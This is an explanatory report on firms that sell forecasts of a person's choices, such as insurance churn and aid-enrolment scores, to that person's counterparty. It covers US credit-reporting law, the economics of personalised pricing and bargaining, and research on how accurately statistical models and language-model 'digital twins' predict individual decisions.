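# Models that predict a person's choices and sell the forecast to their counterparty

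## Who forecasts whom, and who buys the forecast

Companies that hold data about individuals sell forecasts of what those individuals will do, and some of the buyers are about to make a deal with the person being forecast. A car insurer can buy an estimate of which customers will leave at renewal. A college can buy an estimate of how much financial aid an applicant needs before she will enrol. This kind of modelling predates the current generation of AI. In slides for an actuarial seminar, Anderson (2006) paired a model of a driver's expected claims with a model of whether she would accept an invitation to renew. Insurers can now buy faster forecasts that draw on more data, such as an estimate within seconds of a request for a quote or a warning months before a policy runs out.

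In a car insurance renewal, the driver is the person whose choice is predicted, and the insurer is the counterparty. Verisk's June 2026 webinar for insurers, *Predicting Auto Insurance Churn with Behavioral Retention Analytics*, compared two example drivers in the United States, each with five years at the same insurer, full coverage and no claims. During the policy term, one removed a car from her policy and the other swapped one car for another. The two carry the same risk by the usual measures, but in Verisk's records, customers who removed a car were less likely to renew. The clearest sign that a customer was shopping around was a change to her liability limits (the most the insurer will pay to people she injures) just before renewal.

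In this deal, the driver is the predicted person and her insurer is the counterparty. The predictor is Verisk, a data company that serves the insurance industry and sells the forecast to her insurer. Most of the US industry contributes policy records to Verisk's database, which reaches back up to seven years, according to Verisk's *Auto Policy History Analytics* (2025). An insurer therefore supplies its own customers' histories and buys forecasts based on records from all the contributing insurers. Some of what the driver's current insurer learns about her may come from her previous insurers.

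Data can also come from the comparison sites where a customer looks for a better price. Jornaya's *Activate Success Guide* describes a product, Activate, to which an insurer uploads a list of customers it wants to watch, with their phone numbers, email addresses and postal addresses. The insurer updates the list every month. When someone on the list visits a comparison site in the product's network, the insurer gets a file the next day showing what she was shopping for and how often. The guide advises insurers to act on the file the day they receive it. Verisk Marketing Solutions' *Digital Audiences* reports that 55,000 comparison sites are under observation.

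Verisk Marketing Solutions later added a forecast to sightings of shoppers on comparison sites, a score from 1 to 4 for how far along each shopper is. One national insurer found that the rate at which customers left was 120% higher among the most engaged shoppers than among the least engaged. Verisk sold the unit in January 2026, and its buyer, ActiveProspect (2026), renamed it InfutorData that April. The product is still on sale, and InfutorData's *Activate* page still lists current customers among the people a firm can watch. A driver who gathers quotes to bargain with her insurer may therefore alert that insurer that she is shopping.

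An insurer's forecast of a customer's choices is not always bad for her. In Verisk's example, the insurer's software identifies a price-sensitive customer with a young driver in the household and emails her an offer of a good-student discount. A customer who is predicted to stay has more to worry about, because the insurer doesn't need to offer her anything. Bailey writes in *Your Auto Insurer Knows You’re Thinking of Quitting* that insurers use AI to predict who will leave and who will "put up with the increase". But he names no insurer that raises prices based on these predictions, and his publisher, Insurify, earns commission when readers switch.

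### Forecasts made in-house and forecasts bought outside

The predictor and the counterparty can be the same firm. Many insurers, for example, model their customers from their own records. But a driver is in a different position when the insurer buys the forecast from another firm.

An insurer's records cover only a customer's dealings with that insurer. They do not show that she changed companies twice before joining, or that she filled in a quote form elsewhere last night. A predictor that pools records from many firms can supply both facts, so the insurer learns things she never told it.

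She also has no dealings with the predictor. She can complain to her insurer or leave it if it treats her badly, but she is not Verisk's customer and may never have heard of it. The US Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, studied scores that third parties sell to predict people's behaviour. *Consumer Protection* (2022) concluded that people generally do not know how companies score them, and so cannot respond when a score harms them. The auditors read the websites of 49 scores and found that few producers let people see their own data except where a law required it. The 49 were hand-picked, so the finding does not give a rate for the whole industry.

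Buyers may not know how the forecasts are made either. A higher education group told GAO that its member colleges often did not know what data and methods produced the scores they used, sometimes to decide the size of a student's aid. A counterparty may therefore be unable to explain its offer to a person who asks.

### What there is to bargain over

The driver would leave if her premium rose above some amount. Economists call that amount her reservation price, the worst price at which a person would still make the deal. A buyer's reservation price is also called willingness to pay, and a worker's is the lowest wage she would take.

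The insurer also has a reservation price, the lowest premium it would accept rather than lose her. If her reservation price is higher, both can gain from a deal, and the difference between the two prices is the surplus. For example, if she would pay up to $1,400 and the insurer needs at least $1,000, the surplus is $400, and the premium they agree on determines how they split it.

Neither side normally knows the other's figure, and a seller that cannot tell its customers apart often charges them all the same price. Customers who would have paid more then keep the difference. Car insurance has never worked quite like this, because premiums vary with the driver's risk. The nearest equivalent is one price for everyone who carries the same risk. Verisk's phrase "same risk, different behavior" describes a difference between customers that a price based on risk alone would not reflect.

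An estimate of whether a customer will leave comes close to an estimate of her reservation price only when price is among the model's inputs. Anderson listed the change in a customer's premium and competitors' premiums among the predictors of whether the customer will lapse. An insurer with such a model can run it at several premiums and look for the highest one at which most similar customers still renew. The signals in Verisk's webinar sort customers by recent changes to their policies but don't include prices, which the insurer has to add.

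### Risk and choice

All of these deals involve two kinds of forecast. A forecast of risk estimates what the person will cost the counterparty, for instance through a crash or an unpaid loan. A forecast of choice estimates what she will accept, pay or decide, and so how far the counterparty can push her before she walks away. Regulators have begun to notice forecasts of choice. A 2026 proposal by the US Federal Trade Commission on personalised pricing, which Baker McKenzie (2026) summarised, covers prices based on inferences such as "willingness to pay or likelihood of comparison shopping".

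Burning Cost (2026), a practitioner's blog, describes two separate models behind every British car insurance renewal. Actuaries build a claims model from claims data to estimate what the driver will cost. Commercial analysts build a retention model from customer behaviour to estimate the chance that she will leave. The cost estimate sets the floor for the price, and the estimate of leaving guides the discount from the ceiling. In bargaining terms, the insurer gets its own reservation price from the claims model and uses the retention model to help guess the driver's.

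The same data can help predict both a customer's risk and their readiness to leave. In its 2025 white paper, Verisk found that drivers who had switched insurers two or more times had claims costs 2.7 times those of drivers who had not switched. Verisk also offers this switching history to insurers to identify customers who will stay and to separate occasional shoppers from what it calls "hoppers". The 2.7 figure comes from Verisk's own study of data it sells, and Verisk warns that results will differ with an insurer's customers and with how refined its pricing already is. Still, the finding complicates the webinar's premise, because if frequent switching goes with higher claims, two customers who differ in their readiness to leave may also differ in risk.

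It also makes the insurer's motives hard to infer from the premium, since one forecast can justify raising it while the other justifies lowering it. A frequent switcher looks expensive to insure, which is a reason to charge her more, but also likely to leave, which is a reason to offer her a discount. A driver who never switches looks cheap to insure, but also unlikely to protest if her premium goes up. An insurer that prices on switching history can defend the practice with claims data, and that defence may be sound. To find out whether it is also charging people for their loyalty, a regulator would need to know what the insurer built its model to predict, not just which inputs the model uses.

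In some markets the forecast is almost entirely about what a person will choose. GAO described a score that helps colleges "optimize" financial aid. The college looks at which aid packages earlier students accepted and learns roughly how much money it takes to get a similar applicant to enrol. It can then offer her only that much. GAO also gave an argument in favour, which is that the college may be able to spend the savings on another student. That is a real benefit if the college does so, but the applicant whose offer shrank cannot check whether it does.

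*The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), by Shoshana Zuboff, is the best-known general account of this trade. She argues that companies such as Google turn records of people's behaviour into "prediction products", which they sell to business customers and not to the people concerned. She told The Intercept (2019) that the companies keep the raw data because without it they would have nothing. Verisk fits this description only partly, since it sells insurers the policy records as well as the forecasts. Zuboff's early cases came from advertising, where buyers mostly want to know whom to approach. An insurer or employer can use a forecast more directly, to set the person's premium or wage.

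### The Fair Credit Reporting Act

In the United States, the main law on selling information about people for such decisions is the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which dates from the 1970s. It governs consumer reports, which are files or scores that a consumer reporting agency supplies to others for decisions about a person's credit, insurance, employment and a few other matters. The agency may supply a report only for purposes the Act permits. A firm that turns someone down or gives her worse terms because of a report must notify her and, under the U.S. Code, name the agency that supplied it. According to FTC guidance, this also applies when an insurer uses a report to make an unfavourable change to a policy she already holds. She may ask the agency for the information in her file, its sources and the names of those who recently obtained a report on her. She can also dispute mistakes, which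 companies must investigate reasonably and free of charge, according to the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator.

According to Verisk's *FCRA Disclosure Forms*, the driver in the renewal can order a free copy of her policy history once every twelve months and dispute what is in it. But the U.S. Code's section on access, *Disclosures to consumers*, does not require an agency to reveal "credit scores or any other risk scores or predictors". Congress wrote a separate rule that lets people obtain their credit scores and the main factors that lowered them, but GAO found no matching rule for other kinds of predictor. So the driver can check whether Verisk has the right date for the removal of her car, but the access section gives her no right to learn that the removal marked her as likely to leave. Correcting the date does not let her contest that inference.

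Whether the Act applies depends on who made the forecast and how the buyer uses it. GAO treats scores that insurers use to set premiums as covered, while scores designed solely for general marketing may fall outside. The Act could therefore protect a driver when an insurer uses an estimate of her loyalty to set her premium, but not when it uses the same estimate only to decide who receives a discount by email. GAO stresses that coverage depends on the facts of each case. A report that contains only a firm's own dealings with a person is also not a consumer report, so the Act leaves out much of what an insurer infers from its own records and in this respect protects the driver better when the forecast comes from outside.

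The CFPB had proposed extending the Act to data brokers that sell sensitive consumer information by treating them as consumer reporting agencies. It withdrew the proposal after the change of administration in 2025, according to Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026). It also largely suspended new rulemaking on credit reporting, in a year when consumers sent it a record number of complaints on the subject.

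## How a forecast changes the division of a deal

A seller pays for a forecast of buyers' choices because it expects to keep more of the surplus. An example with one seller and many buyers shows how much more. Each buyer wants one unit and has a reservation price, the most she would pay for it. These prices are spread evenly from 0 to 100, so a tenth of buyers would pay at most 10, another tenth between 10 and 20, and so on. A unit costs the seller 20. The seller names a price, and a buyer accepts if it is no higher than her reservation price. Gains and losses are averages across all potential buyers, including those who don't buy.

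At a uniform price p, the share of people who buy is (100 − p)/100, and the seller earns p − 20 on each sale. Its average gain is therefore

(p − 20) × (100 − p) / 100

This is zero at a price of 20, where the seller earns nothing on a sale, and at 100, where nobody buys. It peaks halfway between, at 60. At that price 40% of people buy and the seller earns 40 from each, an average of 16 per potential buyer. Buyers have reservation prices from 60 to 100, or 80 on average, so they gain an average of 20 each, which is 8 per potential buyer. Another 40% would pay between 20 and 60, which is more than the seller's cost but less than its price, so they don't buy. Selling to them would have created an average surplus of 20 each, so another 8 is lost. The total available surplus is 16 + 8 + 8 = 32.

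Suppose the seller buys every buyer's exact reservation price from a predictor. The seller charges each person that amount and turns away anyone whose reservation price is below 20. It sells to 80% of people at an average price of 60, earning an average of 40 per sale, or 32 per potential buyer. Every worthwhile deal goes through, but the buyers gain nothing because each pays the most she would have paid.

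A coarser forecast might tell the seller only whether a buyer's reservation price is above or below 60. For people above 60, the best price is still 60. For those below, the seller's gain is (p − 20)(60 − p)/100, which peaks at a price of 40. A further 20% of people now buy. The seller earns 20 from each of them, which raises its average gain by 4 to 20. These new buyers gain 10 each on average, which raises the buyers' total by 2 to 10. Only people between 20 and 40 still miss out, and the waste falls from 8 to 2. Both sides gain because the seller can offer a lower price to people who wouldn't pay 60 without also lowering it for those who would.

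Adding one more category to the forecast reverses the result for buyers. If the forecast also separates people who would pay more than 80 from those who would pay between 60 and 80, the seller raises the price for the top group to 80. This group is a fifth of all potential buyers, and each of them pays 20 more, so an average of 4 per potential buyer goes to the seller instead.

| What the seller knows | Prices | Seller gains | Buyers gain | Wasted |
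|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about individuals | 60 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Above or below 60 | 60 and 40 | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| Below 60, 60 to 80, or above 80 | 40, 60 and 80 | 24 | 6 | 2 |
| Exact reservation price | Each buyer's own | 32 | 0 | 0 |

When the forecast sorts people into three categories, two-thirds of those who buy pay no more than the old uniform price, yet buyers as a group are worse off than with no forecast. Results from a pricing experiment at the job site ZipRecruiter were similar. The number of customers who pay less is therefore a poor measure of whether customers benefit as a group.

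### The range of possible outcomes

Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2015), in *The Limits of Price Discrimination*, worked out how much each side can gain when a monopolist sorts buyers into groups and charges each group the price that is most profitable for that group. Buyers cannot end up below zero, because they can decline to buy. The seller cannot do worse than with its best uniform price, because it could ignore the groups. The two sides together cannot gain more than the whole surplus. The theorem shows that every division within these limits can result from some way of sorting the buyers. In the worked example, the seller can end up with anywhere from 16 to 32 and the buyers with anywhere from 0 to 16, as long as the total is no more than 32. Kuwahara (2026), in *A Note on 'The Limits of Price Discrimination'*, found counterexamples to a secondary proposition in the paper, but the theorem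 stands.

A forecast could double the buyers' gain from 8 to 16 without changing the seller's profit. It would do this by grouping people who would pay a lot with people who would pay little. Take a group in which three people would pay 30 and one would pay 60. At a price of 30, the seller earns 10 from each of the four, or 40 in all. At a price of 60, it earns 40 from one person and nothing from the rest. Since both prices earn the same, the seller may as well charge 30, and the person who would have paid 60 keeps 30. Bergemann, Brooks and Morris's 2013 working version gives a method for sorting a whole market this way. The lowest-priced group gets everyone with the lowest reservation price and a fixed share of everyone else, and the predictor then repeats the step with the people who remain.

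A forecast designed to help buyers can put two people who would pay the same amount into different groups, which are charged different prices. Both would prefer the cheaper group, so buyers have a reason to disguise what they would pay, even from a predictor meant to help them. The predictor also needs the distribution of reservation prices across the market. Tekdir (2026), in *The Limits of Price Discrimination When the Market Is Unknown*, points out that regulators and platforms rarely know this distribution and usually know at most its range. These problems would make it hard to write a rule that allowed only forecasts that help buyers.

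The bigger obstacle is that the predictors described so far sell to the counterparty, and their prices presumably reflect what the forecast is worth to that side. In the worked example, the two-way forecast is worth 4 to the seller, the three-way forecast 8 and the exact one 16. Bergemann, Brooks and Morris noted in the working version of their paper that an internet company selling such data to producers would want to sell as much of it as possible. They suggested that regulatory pressure or a longer-term business model might lead a company to release the data free instead, in the form that suits consumers best.

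### If the buyer owned her forecast

The exact forecast raises the seller's gain by 16 and lowers the buyers' gain by 8. If buyers owned their forecasts, the seller could pay them an average of, say, 12 for them, and both sides would come out ahead. The seller can pay more than the buyers lose because the forecast allows deals that a uniform price prevents. Ownership would therefore get buyers paid, but it would not stop the sale of forecasts. A ban would spare buyers the loss of 8 but would also prevent those extra deals.

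These averages cover very different people. A buyer who would pay up to 100 loses 40 when the seller learns this, and the seller gains the same 40, so no payment leaves both better off. A buyer who would pay only 40 was not going to buy at 60, so she loses nothing by being predicted, and the seller gains 20. A market in forecasts is simplest if people agree on a payment before anyone knows what the forecast will show, or if they sell as a group. Once each person decides for herself, the people with the most to lose refuse to sell, and the seller can learn something from their refusal.

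### Private information and failed deals

In the example, 8 is lost because the seller sets one price for people it cannot tell apart. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proved that no bargaining rules can fully solve this problem when both sides have private information.

The setting has one seller with one object and one buyer. Each knows what the object is worth to them, but only the range and likelihood of the other's possible values. Either may refuse to take part, and no outsider adds money. If the two ranges overlap and every value within them is possible, no bargaining procedure leads to a sale in every case where the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

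The proof starts from a simplification called the revelation principle. A coordinator who hears both parties' values in confidence could do for them whatever they would do in a given bargaining game, so it is enough to study procedures in which honesty is each side's best policy. A buyer gains by understating her value and a seller by overstating his, so each has to receive enough from the deal to remove the incentive to lie. Together these rewards exceed what the deal produces. If both values are spread evenly from 0 to 100, an outsider would have to contribute 16.7 on average to make every worthwhile sale happen, which is as much as the average surplus.

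When two sides split the difference, a deal can fail even though both would gain from it. They name prices at the same time, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. Suppose the object is worth 60 to the buyer and 40 to the seller. In the equilibrium that Myerson and Satterthwaite describe, the buyer offers about 48 and the seller asks for about 52, so they don't trade and lose a surplus of 20. In this equilibrium, a sale happens only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 25. No other procedure does better on average for this pair, but this one still loses about 16% of the possible gains. A broker who controlled the only channel and maximised its own profit would restrict trade further, to pairs whose values are at least 50 apart, and half of the possible gains would be lost.

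Language models face the same difficulty. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) had five leading models bargain with one another 15,000 times, each with a private reservation price. The most successful model opened with an aggressive price and conceded gradually, which won it the largest share of the surplus and the most deals. Even the strongest models missed some of the possible gains from trade. Successive offers are a slow way to find out what the other side will accept, and a seller with a good forecast can skip most of them.

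Forecasts can rescue deals that private information would otherwise block, which is a serious argument in their favour. But the argument supports revealing the seller's reservation price as much as the buyer's. If buyers knew that the seller's cost was 20 and could make a single final offer, each person who valued the product above 20 would offer 20. Every worthwhile deal would go through, and buyers would receive the full gain of 32.

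### People who turn down bad offers

Real people sometimes refuse offers they regard as unfair. The buyer described so far accepts any price that leaves her better off, however little, so her reservation price equals what the product is worth to her. This is why a seller with an exact forecast can take the whole gain from the deal.

A buyer can gain from being predicted. Suppose the product is worth 100 to her, but on principle she will not pay more than 50 for something that costs 20 to make. At the uniform price of 60, she turns down a deal that would have left her 40 better off. A seller with an accurate forecast of her refusal offers her 50 instead, since earning 30 is better than earning nothing, and she ends up 50 better off.

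The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator can gain by giving up the freedom to concede, as long as the other side knows it. Convincing the other side is usually the hard part, and an accurate forecast convinces them for her. If every buyer refused to give up more than half of the surplus, a seller with exact forecasts would gain 16 and the buyers 16, instead of the seller gaining all 32.

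Bluffing does not have the same effect. If the model is good, a buyer who says she will walk away at 50 but would pay 90 will get an offer close to 90. A refusal also loses its force if the seller commits first, for instance by publishing a price and making no exceptions. Still, the worked example needs an important qualification, because a forecast of choice can protect people who would refuse, even though it exposes those who would give in. An insurer follows the same logic when it offers a discount to a customer it expects to leave.

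### Silence and other people's data

A common proposal is to let people decide whether a seller sees their data. *Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing* (Ali, Lewis and Vasserman, 2019) examines what happens when the seller draws conclusions from a refusal.

In the simplest version of their model, a buyer faces a monopolist and can either prove exactly what she would pay or say nothing. If the seller in the worked example assumes that anyone who stays silent would pay 100, and charges her 100, nobody gains by staying silent, so everyone discloses and the seller takes all 32. Economists call this unravelling. Everyone could also stay silent and pay 60. But Ali and colleagues proved that no buyer does better in any equilibrium than under the uniform price. Anyone who would pay more than the price for silence will stay silent, because if she disclosed, the seller would charge her the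 full amount she would pay. The silent group therefore always includes the people who would pay most, and the seller never gains by charging that group less than 60.

Buyers do better if they can disclose part of the truth, by proving only that their reservation price lies in some range. In one equilibrium, buyers with reservation prices between 60 and 100 pay 60, those between 40 and 60 pay 40, those between 30 and 40 pay 30, and so on down towards 20. Converted to the worked example, the gains are 21.3 for the seller and 10.7 for buyers, with nothing wasted. The two-way forecast in the table makes the first of these divisions. The arrangement holds because a buyer at the bottom of a range could not get a lower price by revealing more. But buyers and sellers have to settle on the same ranges, and the bad equilibria remain possible. A consent box that offers only "track" or "do not track"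 is closer to the all-or-nothing version.

Refusing to share data also fails to protect a person when others have already disclosed enough. A seller that knows what thousands of similar customers paid can estimate what she would pay, even if she has not agreed to share any data. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022) found in *Too Much Data* that this lowers the price of everyone's data. Once other people's data have revealed enough about her, she has less reason to protect her own, so she sells it cheaply, which also reveals something about the next person. Competition between platforms does not solve the problem, and under some conditions people would be better off if the data market closed.

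*The Economics of Social Data* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan, 2020) models the predictor as a company that buys data from consumers and sells it to a producer. The company has to compensate each person only for the extra harm she suffers from sharing her own data, given what everyone else has shared. As the number of people grows, each person's data matter less, and the company ends up with the whole value of the information. In the worked example, a buyer who owned her forecast might therefore be paid far less for it than the 8 it costs her on average.

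The same model also has a more optimistic result. When consumers look alike beforehand and personalised pricing would reduce the total surplus, the company makes more by selling anonymous data about the market than by selling individual profiles. That prediction doesn't fit the insurance products described earlier, which give insurers information about named customers. The model assumes that the company has to pay people for their data, whereas the predictor gets an insurer's policy records without paying the policyholders.

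Hiding can also backfire. *Learning From Social Interactions* (Lin, Duan and Huang, 2024) models a seller that infers what a buyer would pay from her contact with a friend and the friend's purchases. Buyers willing to pay a high price have a reason to avoid discussing the product online, to look unlike each other. But they lose the pleasure of the conversation, and the seller takes into account that silent buyers might be hiding. These buyers can end up worse off than if they had not hidden, while the seller's revenue hardly changes.

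### Rival sellers with the same forecast

A seller with the forecast can't charge as much if a competing seller has it too. Suppose both sellers have costs of 20, and a buyer values the first seller's product at 100 and the second's at 70. Both sellers know this. The second seller would charge as little as 20 to win her, which would leave her a gain of 50. To keep her, the first seller has to leave her at least as much, so it can charge no more than 50. A monopolist with the same forecast would have charged her 100.

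Thisse and Vives built the classic model of this contest in 1988, and *Personalized Pricing and Competition* (Rhodes and Zhou, 2024) works through it and tests how far it extends. Buyers are spread evenly along a street of length 1, with a seller at each end, and prefer the nearer seller. Everyone buys, and production costs nothing. With uniform prices, both sellers charge 1. When both sellers know where each buyer lives and set a price for each, a buyer at the end of the street still pays 1, a buyer in the middle pays 0, and the average price is one half. Prices fall because each seller offers low prices to the other's customers, which forces the other to respond.

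Rhodes and Zhou found that this result depends on how many people buy at the uniform price. If nearly everyone does, competing forecasts help buyers as a group, although people with a strong preference for one seller may pay more. If many people stay out of the market, buyers as a group can lose, because some of them find only one seller's product worth its cost and that seller is effectively a monopolist for them. In a simulation with two sellers and normally distributed values, sellers began to profit from personalised pricing once about 15% of people bought nothing at the uniform price, and buyers began to lose at about 24%. Most drivers have to hold car insurance, so that market is closer to the case where buyers gain, at least if rival insurers see the same forecast.

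Rhodes and Zhou found that when nearly everyone buys, buyers can do worse if only some sellers have the data than if all or none do. A better-informed seller can offer low personal prices to people who would otherwise prefer a rival's product, so some buyers end up with a product that suits them less, while profits across the industry rise. Forcing that seller to share its data, or stopping it from personalising prices, could therefore help buyers. An insurer has this kind of advantage when it learns that one of its own customers has visited a comparison site. Selling mortgage applicants' names to rival lenders, by contrast, spreads the information to competitors.

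The division also depends on what the shared forecast reveals. *The Welfare Limits of Market Segmentation with Captive Consumers* (Tekdir, 2026) studies two sellers whose customers are either captive, meaning that they consider only one seller, or contested. For any given level of industry profit, buyers do worst when the sellers can separate the two groups perfectly, because the sellers can then compete for contested customers without lowering prices for captive ones. If both sellers had a perfect forecast of who will shop around, they could separate the groups this way.

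## How well models predict one person's choices

Unlike the exact forecast in the worked example, real forecasts are often wrong. A seller that trusts a bad forecast will overcharge some buyers and lose them.

An analyst builds a model of choice from records that pair what she knew about each person beforehand (the input) with what that person then did (the target). A learning algorithm adjusts the model until its output fits the targets as closely as possible. The output may be a probability, such as a 20% chance that a customer will leave, or an amount, such as the most a customer would pay. The analyst then tests the model on people whose records she held back, because a model with thousands of inputs can fit its training data by coincidence.

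Shiller (2016), in *Personalized Price Discrimination Using Big Data*, built a model to predict whether a person subscribed to Netflix, which in 2006 rented out DVDs by post. His data covered 61,312 computer users, of whom he held back 5,000 for testing. The inputs were demographic details, the times at which people browsed and the number of visits each person made to each of 4,788 websites. The data showed few actual sign-ups, so Shiller had to guess whether most people subscribed, counting them as subscribers if they viewed more than two pages per visit to Netflix's site.

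The model estimated the probability that a person would subscribe at Netflix's existing prices, but not the person's reservation price, the most they would pay. Netflix charged everyone the same prices, so the data could not show how anyone would respond to different ones. Shiller therefore assumed that Netflix had already chosen its most profitable uniform prices, and used those prices and the company's costs to infer how sensitive customers were to price.

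Shiller (2020) simulated personalized prices for Netflix and estimated that basing them on browsing history would raise profit by 12.99%, against 0.25% for demographics alone. The 2016 draft of the paper put the first figure at 14.55%. It also estimated that some customers would pay nearly double what others paid, and that buyers as a group would lose 1.79% of their gains while total surplus rose by 0.5%. People who visited Wikipedia or Amazon would pay more, which few of them would guess. Netflix never charged these prices, and the results depend on what the paper assumes about the company's existing prices.

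### Accuracy across a group and about one person

Suppose that 100 of an insurer's 1,000 drivers will leave at renewal. A model that gives every driver a 10% chance of leaving predicts the total correctly but doesn't show which drivers are more likely to leave. An insurer that assumes everyone will stay is correct for 90% of drivers.

Suppose a predictor flags 100 of an insurer's 1,000 drivers as likely to leave, and 30 of them do. The forecast is right about those 30 and about the 830 unflagged drivers who stay, so its accuracy is 86%. Assuming that everyone stays would be 90% accurate, so an accuracy figure means little unless it is compared with the score of a simple guess. But 30% of flagged drivers leave, against 8% of the others, and the insurer can act on that difference. A forecast can therefore be useful to the firm that buys it even when it is wrong about most of the people it flags.

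*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, which asked researchers to predict six outcomes for American families when a child was 15, including school grades, eviction and a parent's layoff. The data covered 4,242 families from the child's birth to age 9, with 12,942 variables for each family, and 160 teams sent in valid entries. On a scale where 0 is no better than predicting the average for everyone and 1 is perfect, the best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four. A regression with only four variables did nearly as well as the best entries and beat many of the others.

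These results are a weak guide to forecasts of choice, because families do not choose to be evicted and six years is a long time to look ahead. It is probably easier to predict whether a customer will renew next month. Salganik and colleagues expected predictability to vary with the outcome, the data and the time between them.

### People simulated from interviews and surveys

A language model can predict a person's answer to a question from a description of her alone, even if nobody in its data has answered that question. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. They gave each transcript to a language model, told it to imitate the person and asked it 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes. The simulations matched 69% of people's answers.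 When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched 81% of their own earlier answers. The paper's headline figure of 85% is the simulations' 69% divided by the participants' 81%. Simulations given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 71% on that scale.

In November 2026 the team revised the work, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and adding survey answers to the interviews. The revised simulations matched 73% of people's answers. Picking the most common answer to each question matched 59%, and people matched 80% of their own answers. The simulations therefore closed about two-thirds of the gap between those two baselines.

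The simulations did much worse at predicting choices in five games the participants played for real money, such as dividing a sum with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average error was 0.27 to 0.29, about the same as the 0.28 error from predicting the average choice for everyone. When people repeated the games, their choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21 on average. The simulated players stayed closer than the real ones to whatever would earn the most. Accepting a premium or a wage is more like playing these games than answering a survey of attitudes, so this result is more relevant to bargaining.

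*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia et al., 2025) published the answers of 2,058 Americans to more than 500 questions so that others could build "digital twins", language models that answer as a particular person would. The paper's own twins scored 72% on questions whose answers they had not seen, which is 88% of what people scored when they answered the same questions again. The score gives partial credit for near misses, so even random answers do fairly well.

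In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, a larger team that included Toubia then ran a harder test (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025). They brought back 1,784 of the participants for 19 new studies and compared the participants' answers with their twins' answers on 164 outcomes. The correlation in the table is calculated across people for each outcome. It is near 0 if the twins' answers don't distinguish people who answer high from people who answer low, and 1 if they track the differences perfectly.

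| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None, language model | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Adding the 500 answers to demographics barely improved the twins' accuracy. The answers did make the twins better at distinguishing between people, which is what a counterparty would be paying for, but a correlation of 0.2 is low. The twins' responses also varied less than real people's on 94% of the outcomes.

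In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) compared simulated people with the average answer of the other participants, a baseline that the earlier studies had mostly left out. The average beat the language model by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100 in all four datasets, including the two just described. Once they subtracted the average, the models' predictions accounted for 2% to 11% of the remaining variation among people.

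Most of the remaining variation in people's answers is stable rather than random. Toubia's participants had answered some questions twice, and Ahn and colleagues found that 61% of this variation persisted from one occasion to the next. The models missed most of these stable differences between people. Fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on people's answers, made it worse at recovering people's question-specific differences in both cases Ahn and colleagues tested.

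### Records of the same kind of choice

An older statistical method predicted better than the language model. Ahn and colleagues fitted a ridge regression, a form of linear regression that limits overfitting, to the same personal records. It accounted for 15% of the variation around the average in Toubia's data, compared with 5% for the language model, and 9% compared with 4% in Peng's. The regression had an advantage because it could learn from other people's answers to the question it was predicting. Verisk has the same advantage when it forecasts renewals, because it holds records of many earlier ones. Weak results for digital twins may therefore understate how well a predictor can do with many records of one type of decision.

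A person's own earlier answer to the same question was a better predictor still, recovering 58% of the stable, question-specific differences between people, compared with about 10% for the language model. This suggests that forecasts are likely to be more accurate for decisions people make repeatedly, such as whether to renew a policy, than for one-off decisions.

Past behaviour also predicted choices better than promises did. *Words or Deeds?* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 1,260 rounds of a game in which 42 people at a Chinese university chose whether to cooperate with an AI agent or take advantage of it. Players could talk to the agent before choosing. Given one cooperative and one uncooperative choice picked at random, forecasts based on past decisions ranked the two correctly 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 70% for forecasts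 based on conversation and 79% for forecasts based on both.

Adding the current round's dialogue did change which predictions were wrong. It raised accuracy from 76% to 95% when players kept their word and lowered it from 65% to 17% when they broke it. When a player announced a choice she had not yet made in that game, the models predicted a 69% chance that she would follow through, but players did so only 40% of the time. A bluff may therefore work better against a seller that forecasts from what a customer says than against one that forecasts from her record. The sample is small, though, and the researchers had switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning.

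The largest attempt to learn from recorded choices is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They fine-tuned the language model Llama on more than 10 million choices by 60,092 participants in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicts a new participant's next choice from the experiment's instructions and everything the participant has done in it so far. Converted from the paper's error scores, the typical probability it assigned to the choice people actually made was 64%, compared with 57% for psychologists' specialised models and 56% for Llama without the extra training. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment, but 64% still leaves a lot of doubt about any single choice.

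Critics doubt that Centaur models thinking at all. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2025) tested it on the four tasks where it had done best, but removed the instructions or replaced them with an order always to answer "J". Centaur's predictions got worse but still beat those of the specialised models on every task. On two tasks, they did so even when Centaur was given only the string of past choices. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur relies on statistical cues, such as whether a person tends to repeat her last choice. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) makes the related objection that Centaur models behaviour without cognition.

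An insurer can profit from knowing that a customer will stay even if it doesn't know why, so it has little reason to mind this criticism. The criticism matters more when the insurer changes its offer, because habits that predicted renewal at the old price may not predict it at a new one. Centaur also did worse than an ordinary GPT model when Peng and colleagues used it to build digital twins.

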